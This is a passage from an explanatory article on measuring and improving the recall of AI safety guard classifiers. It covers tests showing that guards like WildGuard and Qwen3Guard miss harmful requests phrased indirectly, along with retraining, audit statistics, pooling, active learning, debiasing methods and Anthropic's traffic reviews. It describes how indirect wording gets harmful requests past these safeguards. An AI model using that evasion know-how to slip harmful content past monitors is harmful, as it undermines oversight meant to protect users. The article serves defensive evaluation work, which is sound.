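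WildGuard can have an AUROC of 0.96 and still miss more than half of these requests at a 1% FPR. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts score higher than every harmful prompt, and the other 98% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then 0.98, but a guard limited to a 1% FPR catches no harmful prompts. The AUROC in the table also covers all 647 indirect requests, including those the chatbot refused.

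A looser threshold helped only partly. Even at a false positive rate of 10%, which would be too high for most products, the guards let through more than a third of the 344 requests on average.

### Explicitness inside a guard

To test whether bluntness itself affects the verdict, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity while leaving the text alone. Karne measured the average difference in activity between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests, then added this difference while the guard read indirect requests from the other half. The chatbot had answered all of the requests used in this test. The share the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

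Karne also computed the difference from 450 harmless prompts written at the same levels of directness. Adding this difference raised the share to 96%, even though no harmful prompts were used to compute it. The guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording itself as evidence of harm. This result comes from one guard and one type of intervention, so it doesn't rule out that Qwen3Guard also represents harm in a way that wording doesn't affect.

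Combining guards helped little. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair let through 108 at a combined FPR of 1.8%, but at that FPR gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. Karne also tested three monitors that read the chatbot's internal activity, and they caught only 21–24% of the answered indirect requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs among the seven monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

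Karne's study shows that the guards depend on explicit wording, but not that they inherited this weakness from a seed rule, because Karne didn't vary how the guards' original training data was chosen or labelled. A team that searches for alarming words will probably collect mostly blunt examples, but so might a team that asks people to invent harmful requests without a word list. Blunt wording may also be good evidence of harm in ordinary traffic.

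### Retraining on several wordings

Karne next fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested them on the other 197. The chatbot had answered 105 of those 197 in indirect form. The versions differed in the wording of their harmful and harmless training examples. For each version, Karne reset the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on WildChat.

| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Recall, answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Mean recall, 24 outside benchmarks |
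|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts and OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Three levels | Ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Three levels | Three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Three levels | Three levels and OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

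Training on harmless prompts that sound harmful is a common remedy for false alarms, and OR-Bench consists largely of such prompts. When Karne added 1,350 of them to the training data for the version trained on the original wording, recall fell from 42% to 4%, far below the guard's recall before any retraining. Karne's explanation is that the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as safe, because these prompts approach harmful subjects indirectly, all carry the label "safe", and were balanced by few harmful examples phrased the same way.

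Training on harmful requests at all three levels but only ordinary harmless prompts produced the opposite error. The guard caught 98% of the answered requests but flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Rewriting the harmless prompts at three levels too removed most of these false alarms and kept recall at 89%. Each style then appeared under both labels, so style alone could no longer predict the label.

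The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates the general improvement, because the test requests came from the same benchmarks as the training requests and were rewritten by the same procedure. On the 24 outside benchmarks, mean recall rose by only 11 points, and adding OR-Bench prompts to this version cancelled that gain.

The retrained guard also flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, many of which contain an alarming word, up from 0.4% before retraining. Karne reduced this to 4.8% by adding harmless requests with alarming words at all three levels and penalising the guard for changing its earlier scores on harmless text. Recall on the answered indirect requests stayed at 88%, but recall on outside prompts that use persuasion fell by 13 points. A team that fixes one shortcut therefore needs to test for others that the new data may have introduced.

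### Auditing what the classifier didn't flag

Karne's test required a prior suspicion, in this case that wording mattered. To look for gaps that nobody suspects, a team can have people label a random sample of the items its classifier passed.

Lawyers face the same problem when they use a classifier to search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define *elusion* as the share of relevant documents among those that nobody has reviewed. For a safety classifier, it is the share of harmful items among those not flagged:

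$$e=\frac{\text{harmful items not flagged}}{\text{all items not flagged}}.$$

If elusion is $e$, a random sample of $n$ unflagged items contains no harmful ones with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest elusion that is still plausible after a clean sample:

$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A sample of 3,000 with no harmful item therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that elusion is at most about 0.1%. This sounds reassuring, but among a million unflagged items it still allows 1,000 misses. If the classifier caught 3,000 harmful items, recall could be as low as

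$$\frac{3{,}000}{3{,}000+1{,}000}=75\%.$$

The table shows how the guarantee improves with the size of a clean sample, for the same million unflagged items and 3,000 catches.

| Items labelled, none harmful | Highest plausible elusion | Misses this allows | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 75% |
| 9,000 | 0.033% | 333 | 90% |
| 19,000 | 0.016% | 158 | 95% |

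Finding a single harmful item in the sample of 3,000 would lower the guaranteed recall from 75% to about 65%. The best estimate would then be 333 misses, or 90% recall, but an estimate based on one item is unreliable.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are right. If annotators recognise only half of the harmful items they read, a clean sample of 3,000 allows 2,000 misses instead of 1,000, and recall could be 60%. Annotators who miss the same content as the classifier, such as a coded insult, would report a clean sample however often that content occurred.

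A small audit shows almost nothing about how well a classifier catches very rare harms. OpenAI found hateful threats in 0.017% of sampled prompts. At that rate, 3,000 random prompts have a 60% chance of containing none, so a classifier that never flagged anything would usually pass an audit of this size. The guarantee of at most 0.1% elusion would be correct, but harm was already rarer than 0.1% before any classifier ran.

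Repeating the audit until it succeeds also invalidates the guarantee. If elusion is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 is clean about 5% of the time. A team that retrains ten times without improving the classifier, and draws a new sample each time, has a 40% chance of at least one clean result. Lewis and colleagues prove that a similar bias affects a popular rule in document review, which stops the search as soon as estimated recall on a sample reaches the target. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, true recall averages about 45% when the search stops. A team can avoid this problem by fixing the number of audits in advance and adjusting its confidence level to account for all of them.

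An audit requires less labeling if it samples some kinds of item more heavily than others, such as items that a second classifier would have flagged. If the team records each item's chance of selection, it can still estimate recall by weighting the sampled items, so that an item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. Every unflagged item needs some chance of selection, though, because the audit can't find misses among items it never samples.

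### Pooling the picks of several classifiers

The same idea can produce better training and test data. In pooling, several different classifiers score a large random collection of text, and people label the items that at least one classifier flags as suspicious. An item that one classifier misses can still enter the pool if another flags it.

Rahman and colleagues trained five kinds of model on five older hate speech datasets. They ran the resulting classifiers on a random collection of tweets and kept every tweet that any classifier scored above a threshold. They then drew a random sample from those tweets rather than taking the highest-scoring ones, which turned out to be less varied.

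About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, compared with less than 3% of tweets in general. To measure variety, the team divided the number of hateful tweets without a listed hate word by the number with one. This ratio was 14.6% for the pooled data, 10.4% for the Founta set, and zero for four datasets built by keyword search.

The improvement over the Founta set is small, and the absolute figures depend heavily on the word list and how it is applied. A ratio of 10.4% means that 9% of the hateful tweets in the Founta set contain no listed word. Yin and Zubiaga, who also started from Hatebase and a list of swear words, put the share at 46%. The comparison within the study is more trustworthy because it uses the same list throughout.

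Pooling also retains some of the effects of keyword selection. At least four of the five datasets used to train the classifiers came from keyword searches, so a hateful tweet in unfamiliar words could score low on every classifier and never enter the pool. The team acknowledges this dependence but points out that a model trained on keyword-selected tweets also learns from the other words in them.

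The new data exposed a possible weakness in three detectors that the researchers retrained on it. BERT caught 55% of the hateful test tweets that had a hate word but 27% (4 of 15) of those that didn't, and the two older models caught 7% and 13% of the tweets without one. With so few tweets, the 95% confidence interval for BERT's 27% recall runs from about 8% to 55%, so BERT might do equally well on both kinds. Pooling made this comparison possible, but a larger test set is needed to tell whether the gap is real.

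Active learning can reduce the dependence on older datasets. In a simulation on the pooled tweets, Rahman and colleagues began with five hateful and five harmless examples, trained a simple classifier, labelled the tweet it considered most likely to be hateful, and repeated the process. After labelling half of the tweets, they had found about 80% of the hateful ones, compared with the 50% or so that random selection would have found. Choosing the tweets most likely to be hateful also worked better than choosing those the classifier was least certain about. But the simulation could only find tweets that pooling had already selected, so it doesn't test whether active learning discovers kinds of hate that pooling misses.

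### Active learning and phrase hunting at OpenAI

Markov and colleagues on OpenAI's moderation team used active learning to choose examples from real traffic for labelling. They combined random items, items the current model scored above a threshold, and items it scored near 0.5. They compared this mixture with random sampling over three rounds, scoring 500,000 items and labelling about 2,000 in each round. The mixture contained 10 to 22 times as many harmful items, depending on the category, and models trained on it improved more in every category.

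Only the random stream can reliably find harmful text that the model confidently scores low, but it is also the least productive stream. If it supplied 500 of the 2,000 items in a round, and self-harm appeared at the 0.09% rate found in the random samples, it would yield about one case of self-harm every two rounds, and the model might already detect that one. Active learning is therefore good at extending a classifier from harm it partly detects to similar harm, but can take a long time to reach an isolated type of harm that the classifier misses.

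The team's checks on its annotators had a similar limit. For each category, auditors reviewed ten items that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%. The second group can reveal harm that annotators missed, but only if the model flagged it.

Markov and colleagues also searched for phrases that the model had overfitted to. They took a training example that the model flagged, then removed one token at a time, choosing the removal that kept the score highest, until the score dropped below 0.8. The remaining text was roughly the part that the classification depended on. On average, this reduced an example from 722 characters to 16.

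For example, the model wrongly called the phrase "all immigrants" hateful. It occurred in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, so it predicted the label well without being hateful itself. The remaining four were too few to correct the association.

To check the phrases at scale, the team compared them with other companies' moderation tools and with a keyword list, and inferred that about 97% were truly unsafe. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the check can miss a model that has learned to flag any text with a slur, even a news report quoting it. The reduction will leave the slur, and the keyword list will confirm that the slur is unsafe. The check is better at finding associations that no word list would contain. Among the other 3%, the team found that full stops could raise the score, that the model had memorised some long examples, and that misspellings caused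 it to make errors.

Internal testers found more shortcuts. The hash sign raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were short tweets. The word "black" raised it too, even in a sentence about hating black cats. The team wrote templates that applied the same insult to either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group name alone determined the label.

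| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| With 60,000 labelled items from real traffic as well | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The scores, measured on real traffic, are areas under the precision-recall curve, which average precision over all levels of recall. The synthetic examples, meant to patch known shortcuts, helped with hateful content, their main target, but labelled real traffic helped much more in all three categories.

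The phrase search also can't find harmful text that the model misses, including text it misses because of inherited gaps. The search starts from text that the model flags, so it can explain only false alarms and correct detections.

### Training beside a rule-only model

A team that already knows the shortcut can also change the training. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a model that sees only the shortcut, such as which listed words a post contains. They then freeze this model and train the main model alongside it, computing the loss from the two models' combined prediction. After training, they use only the main model.

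The simplest combination is called a product of experts. For example $i$, let $p_i$ be the main model's probabilities for each label and $b_i$ those of the rule-only model. The combined prediction is

$$\hat p_i=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(\log p_i+\log b_i\bigr),$$

which multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two labels, this means multiplying the odds.

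Suppose the rule-only model gives a 90% probability of harm to posts with a slur and 10% to posts without one. The main model hasn't learned anything yet and gives every post 50%.

| Post | Correct label | Loss, main model alone | Loss, combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a slur | Harmful | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Friendly use of the slur | Harmless | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Threat without a slur | Harmful | 0.69 | 2.30 |
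| Ordinary post without a slur | Harmless | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The rule-only model already labels the first and last posts correctly, so the main model gains little by learning that slurs mean harm. Most of the loss comes from the friendly use and the threat, which the main model can label correctly only by learning something other than that rule.

The formula assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut reveals nothing about the rest of the text. If this is false, the main model may learn when the rule will be wrong and offset its prediction. Once the rule-only model is removed, the main model then errs in the opposite direction. In a synthetic test with three labels, it gave a probability of 22.5% to the label suggested by a misleading cue, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

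A variant called the learned mixin addresses this by multiplying $\log b_i$ by a weight that the main model computes for each example. Training can drive this weight to zero, which lets the main model learn the shortcut, so Clark and colleagues add a penalty to discourage that. They tuned the penalty on the test set, which makes the results for that version optimistic.

The experiments covered language and image questions, and none involved harmful text. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on a standard dataset tend to predict that it does whenever the sentences share all their words. On a test set designed to expose this shortcut, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. Simply giving more weight to training examples that the rule-only model got wrong did slightly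 better on the shortcut test, at 69.2%.

The method is seriously limited for classifiers that start from seed rules, because it needs examples that contradict the rule. If a rule wrote all the labels, the rule-only model predicts them almost perfectly and leaves the main model little to learn. If a keyword search chose all the examples, they all contain a keyword, so its presence can't explain any difference between them. In both cases, the team first has to collect and label text that the rule missed.

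### Mixed results on toxic language

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried the learned mixin on the Founta tweets. Their main model was RoBERTa, and their rule-only models counted either swear words alone or swear words along with slurs and names of minority groups.

| Training | F1 | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | Harmless tweets with neutral group names flagged |
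|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 64.7% | 10.2% |
| Beside a model that counts swear words | 85.6 | 43.7% | 14.0% |
| Beside a model that counts all listed words | 86.9 | 44.6% | 11.2% |

False alarms on swear words fell by about a third, but F1 fell by 5 to 7 points, and false alarms on group names didn't improve. When the researchers added the word-counting model back at test time, accuracy returned to its original level. The main model had therefore stopped using evidence that was useful on this test set, as WildGuard did when Tasawong and colleagues discounted its keywords.

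The lower F1 doesn't prove that the new classifiers were worse in practice, because the test tweets came from the same partly keyword-based collection as the training tweets. A more relevant test used 3,000 handwritten sentences. Of these, 300 were toxic, and almost none of the toxic ones contained a swear word. Training alongside a rule-only model improved results on this test, but every classifier still did poorly. Removing the reward for relying on swear words didn't teach the model enough about how to recognize toxic sentences without them.

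On the older Davidson dataset, where nearly every tweet contains a keyword, the method seemed to make two of three kinds of false alarm more common. For swear words, the rate rose from 63.6% to 72.7%. These percentages match 7 and 8 out of 11 tweets, and the other two changes are also consistent with a difference of one tweet each, so the experiment shows very little about whether the method works on such data.

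Correcting labels reduced dialect bias more than training the classifier beside a model that saw only the dialect. Zhou and colleagues took tweets in African-American English that annotators had labelled toxic and had GPT-3 translate them into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. After retraining, the false positive rate on African-American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, compared with 16.1% for the other method. The researchers warn against using GPT-3's translations in a real system and recommend hiring people who speak the dialect.

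Later work suggests that accuracy doesn't have to fall. In *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024), the learned mixin lowered accuracy and F1 on familiar data by an average of almost 2.5% but, like most such methods, helped on data from other sources. The paper's own method, which estimates the misleading part of the words' influence, reduced bias and improved accuracy on familiar data.

A team that doesn't know which shortcuts its classifier has learned can use a weak model to find them. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the frozen partner is a model of limited capability, trained on the ordinary labels, that is meant to pick up the easiest patterns. The main model's training then concentrates on the weak model's errors. This could catch shortcuts that nobody would think to list, such as the question words in WildGuard's data. But the easiest patterns in safety data include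 real signs of harm, and the method could discourage the main model from using them. Wrong labels also look like errors by the weak model, so the method could encourage the main model to learn labeling mistakes.

### What developers check and publish

Published evaluations often leave out the figures needed to judge these gaps. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six published defences for systems that connect AI models to outside tools. Only three had a usable reported false-positive rate, each measured under different conditions, and no two headline results were comparable.

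The largest laboratories test on more than fixed benchmarks. Anthropic tested *Constitutional Classifiers++* with human attackers and real traffic, but neither the vulnerability rate nor the refusal rate measures recall on harmful requests from ordinary users.

Anthropic has also looked for harmful conversations its classifiers missed in real traffic. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups conversations by subject without showing analysts the private text. In one study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The researchers compared the average rating in each group with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to possible errors.

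The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in one group, where users asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in another, where users asked for unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. Some conversations in each group may have been acceptable, so these shares don't measure recall. The classifiers also wrongly flagged help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

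This is similar to the audit described above, but with a model instead of human annotators. It covers far more text, but any blind spot that Claude shares with the classifiers stays hidden, because the study treated Claude's ratings as correct. The researchers also say that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

In a more recent case, Anthropic checked past conversations for a rare harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 on every human message from the period and found 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and a random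 30 from the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Reading flagged transcripts can reveal Sonnet 5's false alarms but not its misses. A random sample of the rest would help little, because even if all 3,000 sampled transcripts were clean, about 133,000 of the 133 million could still be harmful. The attack exercises offer a better check. If staff identified the exercise transcripts that contained harmful biology without using Sonnet 5's flags, the share of those transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged would estimate its recall, at least for the kinds of request the testers thought to try.
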